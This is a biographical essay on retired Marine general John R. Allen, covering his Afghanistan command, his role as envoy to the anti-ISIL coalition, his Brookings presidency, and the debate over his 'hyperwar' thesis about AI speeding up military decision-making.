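# John R. Allen: from Marine general to Brookings president and writer on AI and war

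## Military and diplomatic career, 1976–2015

John R. Allen is a retired four-star general of the US Marine Corps. He commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan from 2011 to 2013, served as President Barack Obama's envoy to the coalition against the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL), and was president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, from 2017 to 2022. Since the mid-2010s he has also written about artificial intelligence, especially how military command changes when machines decide faster than people can. Much of that work's authority comes from his experience commanding some 150,000 troops in a war.

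### From Annapolis to Central Command

Allen graduated from the U.S. Naval Academy at Annapolis in 1976 with a degree in operations analysis, the use of mathematics to compare military courses of action. According to his official biography, the U.S. Department of War's *Retired General John R. Allen*, he led a platoon and a rifle company, taught political science at the Academy, ran the Marines' Infantry Officer Course from 1990 to 1992, took a battalion to the Caribbean and the Balkans, and then commanded The Basic School, where new Marine officers train. In January 2002 he became the first Marine to serve as Commandant of Midshipmen, the officer in charge of the Academy students' training and discipline.

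Allen then spent nearly three years at the Pentagon as principal director for Asia and the Pacific. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *John Rutherford Allen*, his work covered China, Taiwan and the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear program, so his later interest in talking with Beijing had a long history.

Between 2006 and 2008 he deployed to Iraq as a deputy commander in Anbar, the western province where Sunni tribes turned on al-Qaeda in a revolt known as the Awakening. The American Academy's admiring biography counts him among the revolt's "principal actors". Michael O'Hanlon, the Brookings scholar who introduced Allen in Brookings' *A Discussion on Afghanistan with General John Allen* (2013), also called him a crucial player, but specified that the Awakening began in the province and the Americans then worked out how to reinforce it. Local men did much of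 the fighting with foreign backing, and Washington would later ask Allen for roughly the same arrangement in Afghanistan on a far larger scale. Before Afghanistan, he spent three years as deputy commander of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East and Central Asia, including six weeks in 2010 as its acting commander.

### Shrinking a war while fighting it

Allen took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan, and of the US troops there outside the NATO mandate, on 18 July 2011. "In the end, together, we will prevail," he said at the ceremony, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Allen takes reins as ISAF commander*. But his orders were to scale down the war. Obama had sent 33,000 extra troops, the "surge", after a review in 2009, and announced in June 2011 that they would all be home by September 2012. In Miklaucic's *Interview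 with General John R. Allen, USMC (ret.)* (2018), published in the National Defense University's journal PRISM, Allen recalled the president's guidance as "to pivot the war", and said that he signed off on withdrawing the first 10,000 troops on the day he arrived.

The first 10,000 surge troops left by 31 December 2011. The other 23,000 had to leave by the end of September 2012, which meant withdrawing them during the summer fighting season. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta declared the withdrawal complete on 21 September (Parrish, *Panetta Announces Completion of Afghanistan Surge Drawdown*, 2012). The number of American troops had fallen from about 100,000 to 68,000 in fourteen months.

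While withdrawing troops, Allen also had to hand the lead in combat to Afghan army and police units, region by region, and turn coalition combat units into advisory teams that lived and worked beside the Afghans. He had to shrink the network of bases as well. There were more than 800 when he arrived; about 500 closed within a year, and some 180 remained by March 2013. With fewer foreign troops, the Afghans had to fight sooner and needed advisers more, and those advisers worked in small groups among armed men they did not know well. NATO's timetable called for the Afghans to lead everywhere in 2013 and for ISAF's mission to end on 31 December 2014.

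On 22 March 2012 Allen told a U.S. Senate committee why he was confident in the Afghan force's readiness. The Afghan army and police had grown from 276,000 to 330,000 in a year, on the way to 352,000. Over the previous five months, 89 percent of conventional operations had paired coalition and Afghan troops, and Afghans had led 42 percent. These figures measure size and activity, not whether an Afghan unit could feed, move or repair itself. Allen's remarks at Brookings a year later suggest that this was still far off. Logistics, engineering and aviation were only "beginning to emerge" as specialties, just over half the force could read at first-grade level, and losses from desertion and other attrition had risen in the army. Allen never doubted that individual Afghans would fight, but he worried about whether their officers could plan and lead.

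The senators argued mostly about American troop numbers. When John McCain pressed him for a firm commitment, Allen said that he would need "significant combat power in 2013" and called the remaining 68,000 troops a good "going-in" number, according to Government Executive's *Afghan war commander* (2012). The committee's chairman, Carl Levin, by contrast, wanted Washington to keep to the handover schedule, according to KTAR's *Afghan commander says he needs solid force in 2013*. Allen put off a recommendation until he had seen how the summer went, a sound approach that also delayed the decision until after the presidential election.

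Because of the early departures, Allen conceded that ISAF would have neither the time nor the troops for the large clearing operation originally planned in the east, along the Pakistani border. He substituted what planners called a layered defense in depth. Village police would hold the settlements, national police would support them, and the army would hold key terrain and strike at the routes from Pakistan, with commandos and armored battalions in reserve. The aim was to protect Kabul rather than end the insurgency. Allen said the insurgency would continue after 2014 and that the test was whether it threatened the state's existence. The plan failed that test in August 2021, although conditions by then were very different from those he had assumed.

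Allen thought that holding together the coalition of 28 NATO members and 22 partners mattered more to the campaign than anything else. Some governments were already impatient, and France meant to bring its combat troops home by the end of 2012. He was still defending the allies in January 2026, after President Donald Trump disparaged their part in the war. In *Statement by General John R. Allen on Comments About NATO Role*, Allen (2026) wrote that any suggestion that they held back from combat was "simply false", and that several had contributed more than the United States in proportion to the size of their forces. He doesn't mention that some governments restricted where their soldiers could fight, but those restrictions do little to support the general charge, given the list of countries whose dead he watched go home. The coalition lost 561 troops in action during his 19 months of command.

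### The crises of 2012

In January a video emerged of US Marines urinating on dead Taliban fighters. In February American personnel at Bagram air base burned copies of the Koran, and 32 Afghans died in the riots that followed. In March an American soldier left his base in Kandahar province's Panjwai district and murdered 16 civilians. Throughout this period, Afghan soldiers and police were also attacking the coalition troops they served with. By the day of the Senate hearing, the coalition had lost 61 troops in action since New Year, 13 of them apparently killed by Afghan colleagues.

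Allen apologized publicly for the burnings, ordered an investigation and had the whole force retrained in handling religious material. When a gunman killed two American officers inside the Interior Ministry in Kabul, Allen temporarily pulled coalition advisers out of the ministries. After Panjwai, President Hamid Karzai said he was at "the end of the rope" over civilian deaths and demanded that US troops leave the villages, MPR News reported in *US commander in Afghanistan* (2012). The demand threatened a central part of Allen's plan, because American special forces were training the village police who formed its lowest tier.

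Karzai did get control over two practices that Afghans especially resented, the detention of Afghans by foreigners and night raids, in which special forces searched homes for insurgents after dark. In March 2012 Allen and the Afghan defense minister, Abdul Rahim Wardak, signed a memorandum to move the detention sites to Afghan control within six months. A second memorandum, signed in April, put Afghan units in the lead on night raids, which commanders prized, and required Afghan approval for them. The two agreements cleared the way for the long-term partnership agreement that Obama and Karzai signed in May. The detention handover missed its deadline, and the Americans finished transferring the main prison, at Bagram, only in March 2013. Allen gave up some freedom of action in return for the Afghan government's consent, without which there would have been no advisory mission to hand on.

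He came to see the killings by Afghan troops as perhaps the gravest danger. The Taliban could not beat the coalition in the field, he argued at Brookings, but these attacks could break the will of the governments that supplied the troops. In January, an Afghan soldier who had heard about the video killed four French advisers. Allen flew to Paris within hours and was handed a newspaper that attributed such deaths to irreconcilable cultures. He rejected that as the sole explanation. Intercepted Taliban communications suggested a deliberate effort to separate advisers from the men they advised, and he decided to treat the attacks as an enemy tactic that required more than cultural training. The coalition posted armed soldiers, called "guardian angels", to watch over their comrades among Afghans, and overhauled its training before and during deployment. It also worked with the Afghan ministries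 to tighten vetting and share counterintelligence.

O'Hanlon estimated that attacks had fallen by half or more by March 2013. The winter lull and the smaller number of foreigners within reach may explain some of the decline. Diagnosing the cause also partly meant choosing a remedy. Allen had told the Senate that the Koran burnings seemed to have moved some of the killers, and no vetting system detects a grievance only a week old. But the advisers stayed in place, which was the aim.

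### The command in hindsight

Allen's account of the withdrawal changed after he left the military. In March 2013, still on active duty, he told the Brookings audience that withdrawing 23,000 troops had been a chance to move the Afghans into the lead early, and that they "turned out to be better than we thought". Five years later he told Miklaucic that the same withdrawal "hastened the movement of Afghans into the fight before they were ready". He, his predecessor David Petraeus and others had wanted the surge troops to stay well into 2013.

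A serving general does not usually contradict the president's decision in public, so the change is not surprising. For the same reason, the confident statements of 2012 and 2013 are poor evidence of the condition of the Afghan forces.

In the 2018 interview, Allen also disclosed that he had recommended 13,600 American troops and about 6,000 from other countries for the period after 2014, a number he had declined to give in 2013. That force would have been enough to keep advisers in direct contact with most of the Afghan force before gradually withdrawing them to higher headquarters. Washington chose a smaller force on a short timetable. He thought the commitment should have lasted at least ten years and that commanders should have stayed for two to four years each; he had been the fourth four-star general in four years to deal with Karzai.

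The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021. Two days earlier, when most districts were already lost, Allen (2021) had urged the president in *Biden must reverse his decision to quit Afghanistan* to draw a public red line around the capital, put combat units on notice to return and consider reopening Bagram. On 23 August, in *the US must be realistic about its influence over the Taliban*, Allen (2021) wrote that "the decision to withdraw was correct" and condemned only the manner of the withdrawal. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier position, since he had first called for reversing the decision itself because American interests required a presence.

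By 2026 he had returned to the case for staying in Afghanistan. The notes to his episode of the podcast Summation, *Retired 4-star General John Allen on Iran, AI hyperwar, and Taiwan's future*, summarize his claim that 2,500 troops "could have changed everything". The 2021 article explains how so few could have mattered in a country that 150,000 had not pacified. American contractors maintained the Afghan air force's helicopters and attack aircraft, and they left with the troops. Air strikes also needed controllers on the ground. A small garrison would have kept the contractors and controllers in place while Afghans went on doing the fighting. Ryan Crocker, the US ambassador in Kabul for part of Allen's command, makes a similar argument in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The War in Afghanistan Is Over. Or Is It?*, saying that the Afghan forces collapsed after Washington had signaled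 that it was leaving and removed their support.

Some of Allen's colleagues disagreed at the time. In Afzal and Alaaldin's *Around the halls* (2021), a collection of Brookings scholars' reactions to the fall of Kabul, Vanda Felbab-Brown wrote that keeping American troops in Afghanistan for several more years would have delayed the collapse but not prevented it. She blamed weak security forces, self-interested and corrupt government, and Pakistan's continuous support for the Taliban. Shibley Telhami thought the speed of the army's disintegration partly vindicated the decision to leave. Felbab-Brown's list closely matches the one Allen gave in 2013, when a reporter asked what could go wrong and he named Pakistan and corruption, but Allen believed that time would fix these weaknesses.

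Another problem is that 2,500 troops might not have been enough for long. Under the February 2020 agreement, the Taliban had stopped attacking Americans in return for a promise that they would leave. If the small force of early 2021 had stayed, the attacks would probably have resumed. Allen himself had told Miklaucic that 9,000 troops, dwindling to 500, was never going to work. He could answer that the Afghans of 2021 needed less help than those of 2015, which is plausible for aircraft maintenance and air strikes.

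Allen's narrower claim, that a small presence would have prevented a collapse that summer, is strong, and Felbab-Brown comes close to granting it even while objecting. It is much less certain that such a presence would have produced a state able to survive alone. Opinion has not settled against Allen. The Atlantic Council's *The six strategic mistakes that led to US defeat in Afghanistan* (2026) also attributes the defeat more to decisions than to inevitability.

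### Retirement, and an envoy without troops

Obama had chosen Allen to lead US European Command, but Panetta suspended the nomination in November 2012 while Pentagon investigators examined e-mails between Allen and a civilian in Florida. They cleared him of misconduct in January 2013. Allen handed over command in Kabul on 10 February. He then asked to retire, rather than take the European post, because his wife was seriously ill.

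After retiring, Allen advised the Pentagon on Middle East security, leading talks with Israel and the Palestinian Authority, and held a fellowship at Brookings from June 2013. ISIL captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014, and by September Obama had named Allen special presidential envoy to the coalition forming against it.

As envoy, Allen commanded no troops. He worked from the State Department, while General Lloyd Austin, at Central Command, ran the air campaign and the military training effort. Allen could ask governments for aircraft, trainers, money, police cooperation or the use of a base, and could carry one government's conditions to another, but he could not give orders. The coalition had five lines of effort: giving military support to local forces, stopping the flow of foreign fighters, cutting off ISIL's money, providing relief and stabilization for people in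 recaptured areas, and countering ISIL's propaganda. The best argument for having an envoy was that four of the five lay largely outside any general's authority.

Allen recalled that 65 countries had joined the coalition by its first full meeting, in Brussels on 3 December 2014, and that 58 attended. The American Academy's biography credits him with bringing the coalition to 65 members, the number usually given for the end of his tenure. If his memory is right, nearly all the recruiting took place in the first three months, and the remaining year went into persuading members to act. The biography also credits him with "effectively halting" ISIL's advance on Baghdad, which is too generous, because Iraqi soldiers, militias and American aircraft that were not under his command stopped the advance.

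Results on the ground were mixed. Kurdish fighters with American air support drove ISIL out of Kobani, on the Syrian-Turkish border, in January 2015, and Iraqi forces retook Tikrit in the spring. In May ISIL seized Palmyra in Syria and Ramadi, the capital of Anbar, where Allen had served. Allen told Miklaucic that by 2015 the coalition saw a "monster with three heads": the core in Iraq and Syria, the "provinces" formed by jihadist groups elsewhere that took up ISIL's flag, and a network that recruited and planned over encrypted phones. The network worried him most. He left the post on 12 November 2015, the day before ISIL attackers killed 130 people in Paris.

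The arrangement could be criticized because nobody below the president controlled both the military and diplomatic sides of the campaign, so Allen, as envoy, made promises to allies about operations he could not direct. In the 2018 interview, he argued that the United States should never have taken on ISIL alone, that China and Russia would have blocked a United Nations operation, and that the job could not have been done without the coalition's forces and money. These are good reasons for having a coalition, but they do not quite answer the criticism of the envoy's limited powers.

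Later events reflect better on Allen. Obama gave the same post to Allen's deputy, Brett McGurk, and under that divided structure Iraqi forces retook Mosul in 2017 and Syrian partners captured ISIL's last territory in 2019. The split in authority may have slowed the campaign, but it did not prevent ISIL's territorial defeat. When asked in July 2018 whether ISIL was beaten, Allen said no, because the idea had survived. By then, the network's use of commercial technology had become part of his larger worry about machines and the speed of war, which he had been discussing with the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain since about 2015.

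## Hyperwar: the argument about AI and the speed of war

Amir Husain, an entrepreneur in Austin, Texas, had worked for years on software that attacks and defends computer networks with little human direction when he met Allen. The news outlet Fifth Domain interviewed Husain in August 2017 and reported, in an article on the defense technology site C4ISRNET, that he and Allen had started discussing hyperwar a few years earlier. Both had already been thinking about autonomy in war, Husain as a scientist and Allen as a strategist.

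In June 2016 Allen joined the board of Husain's company, SparkCognition, which sold machine-learning software for detecting cyberattacks and protecting industrial equipment. In the company's announcement, SparkCognition (2016), he gave national security and the growing cyber threat to critical infrastructure as his reasons. He did not mention autonomous weapons or explain what had first drawn him to AI. Two years later he told Miklaucic that technology was "galloping away" from government's ability to understand it. He did not connect this to anything he had seen in command, so it would be a guess to say that Afghanistan led him to AI.

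The two men published "On Hyperwar" in July 2017 in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. A second *Proceedings* article followed in 2018, along with *Hyperwar: Conflict and Competition in the AI Century*, a collection of essays from SparkCognition's own press. The book's contributors included Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who has since written sharp warnings about where hyperwar could lead.

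The idea was also useful to the company. When Work joined its advisory board, Husain said in the SparkCognition announcement that he would "further refine our concept of Hyperwar". The firm was then expanding into defense. In May 2020 it formed a subsidiary for government and military customers and put both Work and Allen on the board, according to Edwards (2020), in *SparkCognition Launches Government-Focused AI Subsidiary With DoD Vets as Board Members*. Husain said at the launch that the company had invented AI-powered weapon systems and patented many of them, according to Naya Daur (2020). Allen is a co-inventor on five AI patents, according to GLOBSEC US Foundation's *General John R. Allen*. So he was urging Washington to quickly buy the kind of product his company made. The 2018 article disclosed his board seat. His interest is a good reason to check the forecast against events, though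 it does not make the argument wrong.

### Taking people out of the loop

In the collection, Husain and Allen acknowledged that people had already used "hyperwar" in the Second World War for a conflict with many theaters around the globe. They redefined it as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop.

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. A fighter pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it is and what it will probably do, chooses a maneuver and carries it out. The maneuver changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. A pilot who completes the cycle faster than an opponent is acting on a situation the opponent has not yet understood. Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, added that each phase contains smaller loops, so a war consists of an enormous number of loops running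 at once.

This is why the argument is so strongly against human involvement. If software finds a target in two seconds but an officer needs a minute to approve the shot, only removing the officer would save much time. Husain told Fifth Domain that the cycle would shrink "to nothingness", with commanders supplying their intent and machines conducting much of the war. He left the decision to start a war to people, and he thought that pulling the trigger might need a person for the foreseeable future, especially in smaller conflicts.

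### What speed is supposed to buy

One of the four effects Allen and Husain claimed was an almost unlimited capacity to command. People can make only so many decisions before they tire, and tired people fall back on instinct. Husain and Allen cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on judges who decided appeals badly when short of glucose. Other researchers have disputed that finding, but the point about fatigue doesn't depend on it. Software doesn't tire, and an army can copy it onto cheap hardware as often as it likes, but every copy will make the same mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this problem algorithmic monoculture, in which everyone relies on shared models and nobody is left to notice what the models miss.

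The effect that matters most for winning battles is simultaneous, closely coordinated action. A small force can beat a large one if it is stronger at the place and time of each fight, and strikes and disperses before enemy reinforcements arrive. Allen and Husain gave no figures for this, so the following example is not theirs.

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, proposed a simple model of combat in 1914. If every fighter can aim at any enemy, each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. When both sides are equally skilled, the difference between the squares of their numbers stays constant. If 150 fighters meet 100 and fight together, they destroy the smaller force and have about 112 left, the square root of 150² − 100². But if the 150 are split into three groups of 50, too far apart to help one another, the 100 can defeat them one at a time,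 with about 87 left after the first fight, about 71 after the second and 50 after the third.

The machines are meant to find the isolated group and bring everyone to it at once. In 2021, Husain described how a program might do this by dividing the battlefield into cells and estimating how much force each side could bring to bear on each cell over a short period. A hypersonic missile can reach far more cells than a tank. The program would then look for the plan that wins the most with the least movement and loss, and it could improve by playing against itself millions of times. No human staff could keep up with thousands of such estimates. However, the estimates depend on sensors that an enemy will try to fool. The advantage also lasts only while the enemy is slower, because three groups of 50 with similar software would join up or scatter.

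Husain and Allen also promised simpler logistics. Robots need energy and ammunition but no food, clothing or medical rescue, and they consume little while they wait. More of the force can therefore fight, and less of it has to handle supply. Husain and Allen did not discuss maintenance, which is surprising because Allen later argued that Afghanistan's air force could not do without its American repair contractors.

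The last effect was instant adaptation of missions. People would give broad instructions, and machines would revise the plan as events changed, as when a swarm of drones redistributes its tasks after losing some of its members. This is easy to believe when the swarm has a known target, but harder to believe when the change is political, such as a ceasefire rumor or a village switching sides, because somebody then has to decide whether the mission still makes sense.

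### Who gains

In the August 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Allen and Husain turned from the battlefield to the balance of power. They argued that if machines replace soldiers, population stops being a good measure of strength, and they drew six implications from this.

The paper argued that small, rich countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Qatar would gain most, because they could buy talent, patents and factories, and deploy barely manned fleets. Insurgents would gain too. ISIL had already dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters, and 13 drones had attacked Russian bases in Syria. The Russians stopped those drones with guns and jamming, but the paper raised the question of what a larger attack under AI control would have done. Regional powers with nuclear weapons could use autonomous forces against their rivals more freely while staying below the nuclear threshold.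 Countries with large, aging arsenals could modernize them cheaply by adding sensors and software, as China was doing with fighters designed in the 1950s.

The fifth implication was the possible collapse of privacy. They argued that a state able to monitor everybody all the time may not leave the room for dissent that remains when it can tap only a few thousand telephones.

The sixth raises a problem for Allen and Husain's own case. More precise weapons, and commanders willing to risk machines, should mean fewer civilian deaths. But Allen and Husain worried that war would become easier to justify when the losses were machines. They asked whether more frequent small campaigns would lead to escalation, and answered that this "remains to be seen". They still recommended more investment, because they thought the benefits of a faster OODA loop were too large to ignore. Their worry did not change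 the recommendation, though it might have led them to ask which uses of autonomy to avoid.

Taiwan's defense ministry, which has an interest in how a small, rich country might defend itself against a large one, published a translation of the article in one of its journals as Allen and Husain (2019), *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*.

Allen also took the idea to NATO. In 2017 he led a review of the alliance's future for GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava. The report urged the allies to invest more in AI, partly to counter Russia, and proposed a center for the study of hyperwar and a European version of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Speed is a problem for an alliance because forces that decide in seconds cannot easily fight beside forces that need minutes or must first consult their capitals. Allen wrote about Europe's defenses again in *Future War and the Defence of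 Europe* (2021), with Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, and the British strategist Julian Lindley-French. The book has since appeared in German, Romanian and Ukrainian.

### Escalation, judgment and command

Scharre accepts much of the forecast and fears the result. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he compared automated warfare to automated stock trading, where programs reacting to one another have caused "flash crashes" within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly. Nobody can suspend a battle this way, so two autonomous forces could turn an accident into a "flash war" before either government understood what had happened. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, he discussed Allen and Husain's term directly and wrote that people might still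 choose to begin a war but lose the ability to limit or end it.

Husain had recognized part of the difficulty in 2017, when he said that too little human control too soon would compromise safety, while too much would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy. This describes the dilemma fairly but doesn't resolve it. In a December 2021 talk, Allen argued for a strategy that would increase the danger. According to the organizers' summary, Allen and Hussein (2021), *AI Will Change War*, he wanted the United States to move through the loop so fast that opponents would have to cut their own to zero, which would lead to their "moral collapse". But an opponent with no time left might instead hand the decision to machines, which is how Scharre's flash war would begin.

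In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which Brookings published while Allen was its president, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay challenge the idea that faster machines make people less necessary. They distinguish prediction, which means filling in missing information, from judgment, which means deciding what outcomes are worth. In the OODA loop, prediction belongs mostly to orienting and judgment to deciding. AI makes prediction easier, and when one good becomes easier to get, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. So an army with many more predictions needs more judgment to act on them.

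If a commander can specify in advance exactly what to do in each situation, one human judgment can govern thousands of automatic actions. Allen and Husain describe this kind of war. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect such automation in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals clear. People keep the advantage in strategy and command, where the data are poor and the goals disputed. The dangerous case is a clear goal with bad data, such as when a machine is ordered to destroy enemy vehicles but can't reliably tell them from buses. An intelligent enemy will also try to change the problem once the machine has learned to solve it.

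Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, go further and argue that machine learning cannot do a commander's job even in principle. Machine learning is inductive, meaning it generalizes from many past cases. Command requires abduction, reasoning from a few odd facts to the explanation that best fits them, often in a situation with no close precedent. They conclude that more data and computing power will not give machine learning this ability.

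Husain's 2021 article comes closest to a reply, though he named no critic. He complained that skeptics concluded nobody could ever build an AI capable of long-term autonomy in battle because none existed yet. This objection has some force against Hunter and Bowen, whose "never" looks much less safe now than it did in 2023. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system drew up courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of its solutions viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their solutions were rated viable.

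But the vendor had cleaned and translated the data before the software received the problem, and "viable" meant roughly that a plan could work with the available fuel and forces. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The result fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument quite well. Once somebody has defined the problem and prepared the data, the machine easily outperforms people, whose work shifts to the preparation and the final choice.

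Allen's own view was closer to the critics' than the word "hyperwar" suggests. At Princeton in October 2019, he said that AI was "nowhere near" being able to judge whether an attack is necessary, whom it may target and how much force is proportionate, according to Princeton Engineering's *Avoiding dangers of AI in warfare requires responsible U.S. leadership*. He praised Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Hyperwar would eliminate the time that Petrov took to decide. To address this tension, Allen developed proposals at Brookings for norms and human oversight.

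### Ukraine and Iran

By 2021 Husain thought that most of the scenarios in the 2018 collection had "already come to pass", but his evidence didn't fully support that. He cited the 2019 attack on the Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq, which showed that cheap weapons could hit a valuable target from far away, but not that machines had chosen the target. He also cited China's conversion of old J-6 and J-7 fighters into drones, but the August 2018 article had described that program as years old, so it was hardly a successful prediction. His third example was the Turkish TB2 drones that destroyed Armenian armor in 2020, though he noted that pilots might have controlled them from hundreds of miles away.

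Judging the wars since also requires distinguishing AI that helps people find and choose targets from weapons that strike without human direction. In June 2025 Allen said that the war in Ukraine was turning the theory of hyperwar into reality, according to Ukrinform's *U.S. General*. He described the first kind of AI, saying that Ukraine's forces "fight from the cloud" and use AI to manage enormous amounts of data and direct very precise fire. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, published by the US Army War College, uses an illustrative scene to show how this is meant to work with DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system. The software flags a halted armored column as a possible artillery position, and an officer looks at the alert and requests the strike.

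Allen also praised Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine's security service hit four Russian airfields at the same time on 1 June 2025. The operation fits his theory well as an example of small forces striking several decisive points at once. But Ukrainian officers had spent about eighteen months preparing it, so it succeeded more because of patience and secrecy than because of a short decision cycle.

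The war in Ukraine does support Allen's view that weapons are becoming more autonomous. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, which gives both sides a strong reason to let the drone finish the attack alone. Husain and Allen had identified this weakness of remote control in 2018. According to the notes to the Summation podcast, Allen's view in 2026 was that autonomous weapons were advancing in Ukraine faster than any defense department had predicted. However, letting a drone fly the last stretch to a target its pilot chose is still far from automating a whole war.

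The Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, is harder to assess. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Bateman and Manson (2026) call it the first full-scale AI war the United States has fought, but stress that key details remain hidden, including which decisions the military has automated. They describe fully autonomous weapons as already in testing, which is different from general use. An analysis in Small Wars Journal calls the conflict an evolving "global hyperwar system", but the term there also covers attacks on data centers and disruption of gas supplies, so its meaning is much broader than machines deciding alone.

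Allen had also come to use "hyperwar" more loosely. In the 2021 talk he defined it as the acceleration of conflict through advancing technology and did not mention people disappearing from the decision loop. That definition covers the wars in Ukraine and Iran, but also most wars since the invention of the telegraph. The public evidence does not show that either war meets the 2018 definition. The Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds but leaves target selection to people, according to Richards and Arrington.

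Human selection may mean little if the options come too fast to examine. Johnson (2022), in a critique of automating the OODA loop, argues that the line between a machine's analysis and a person's decision will blur, making limits on AI hard to enforce. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn of automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's recommendation without judging it. Allen made a similar point at Princeton, saying that officers must learn to distrust what automated systems recommend. An officer who approves every suggestion within two seconds is formally in the loop but has little influence on the decisions. Militaries could therefore approach hyperwar without fielding a weapon they would call autonomous.

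Forecasts of when the rest might follow vary widely. Scharre told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that it might take several decades for the tempo of war to exceed what people can handle. A former CIA chief expects autonomous systems, and the beginnings of larger systems made up of them, in about four years, according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026). Both could be right, since autonomous weapons can become common well before they run a whole war.

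Allen and Husain predicted that war would speed up and that the slower side would be unable to respond. So far, the war in Iran is evidence against their prediction. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed there again, even with AI's help. Finding and hitting targets faster does not make a government give in. Goldfarb and Lindsay had warned in 2020 that wars fought with AI could "drag on with ambiguous results".

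## The Brookings presidency and AI policy, 2017–2022

Allen worked out most of his views on controlling military AI while running the Brookings Institution, one of Washington's oldest think tanks. It began in 1916 as the Institute for Government Research and took its present name in 1927. Brookings is a private nonprofit whose scholars work mainly on economics, foreign policy and American government, and many of them have served in Republican or Democratic administrations. They publish in their own names, so what Allen wrote there was never the institution's policy, though his position as president gave his papers weight.

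Allen first joined Brookings in 2013, left to serve as Obama's envoy and later returned. On 4 October 2017 Brookings (2017) announced that he would be its eighth president, and listed AI among the subjects he had already written about there. He took office on 6 November, succeeding Strobe Talbott, who had led the institution for more than 15 years. In a welcome published by Brookings (2017), a colleague mentioned Allen's part in dialogues with Chinese, Korean and Indian counterparts, so his later talks with Tsinghua University continued work he was already doing.

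Brookings had studied technology before Allen became president, but its work on AI grew considerably under him. According to Brookings, its technology scholars began surveying thousands of American internet users about facial recognition and driverless cars in 2018, and wrote for a new series of essays on AI. Allen introduced the series in *A blueprint for the future of AI*, and that June he chaired a panel on AI and security at a conference, Brookings' *The Dawn of a New Era* (2018). By August 2020 Brookings also had an Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, which aimed to find "governance models and best practices" for new technologies, according to AllSides' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative* (2020).

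The money came from both foundations and the industry. The Sloan Foundation gave Brookings' Center on Regulation and Markets $750,000 in 2022 for work on several subjects, including AI, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Brookings Institution* (2022). Amazon funded the first of Allen's two main works on AI policy. The initiative outlasted his presidency, and in January 2025 Brookings appointed Elham Tabassi, a federal AI standards official, to run it. Interest in AI was rising across Washington in these years, so it is hard to tell how much of this would have happened under another Brookings president.

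### Two works with Darrell West

Allen wrote both works with Darrell West, a political scientist who directed Brookings' Governance Studies program. *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (2018) surveys the use of AI in finance, medicine, policing, transport, cities and war, and makes nine recommendations.

West and Allen complained that the United States had no national strategy for data. Companies held most of it, researchers could not get access to it, and often nobody knew who owned it. They wanted government and business to share more data while protecting privacy, and pointed to the National Cancer Institute, which lets certified researchers query health records without identifying the patients. They thought Washington spent too little on AI research, citing Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who put unclassified spending at $1.1 billion. They wanted schools to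 train more data scientists and engineers and to teach critical reasoning. They also supported a bill to create a federal advisory committee on AI, but asked Congress to give it 180 days to report instead of the proposed 540.

West and Allen wanted governments to set broad objectives and leave the workings of particular algorithms alone. They thought that prying open "black boxes" would slow innovation, and that Europe's new data protection rules would hurt European companies, for instance by making it harder to build the detailed maps that self-driving cars need. They proposed addressing bias by extending existing discrimination law to digital platforms. Leaving algorithms alone would make that law harder to enforce, because people who cannot examine how a system reached its decisions will often struggle to prove that it discriminated against them. West and Allen did ask for more transparency,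 but did not specify how much.

The recommendation on human oversight is the least developed of the nine. West and Allen mostly listed other people's proposals, such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni's rule that an AI system should disclose that it is not human. They ended with an experiment that asked 1.3 million people whom a runaway car should kill, so that software could apply their combined preferences. This would automate an ethical decision, which is nearly the opposite of human oversight. The recommendation does not mention weapons. In an earlier passage on hyperwar, West and Allen treated human control mainly as a problem of competition. They wrote that China and Russia were "not nearly so mired" in the ethical debate, and that where the West put its "humans in the loop" would determine whether it could compete.

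Brookings disclosed Amazon's funding, Allen's seat on SparkCognition's board and his advisory role at another technology firm, Amida. The board seat is relevant because West and Allen advised moving vulnerable computer systems to "cognitive AI platforms" that could recognize malicious code nobody had seen before, the kind of product SparkCognition sold. Many people with no stake in such a company gave similar advice in 2018.

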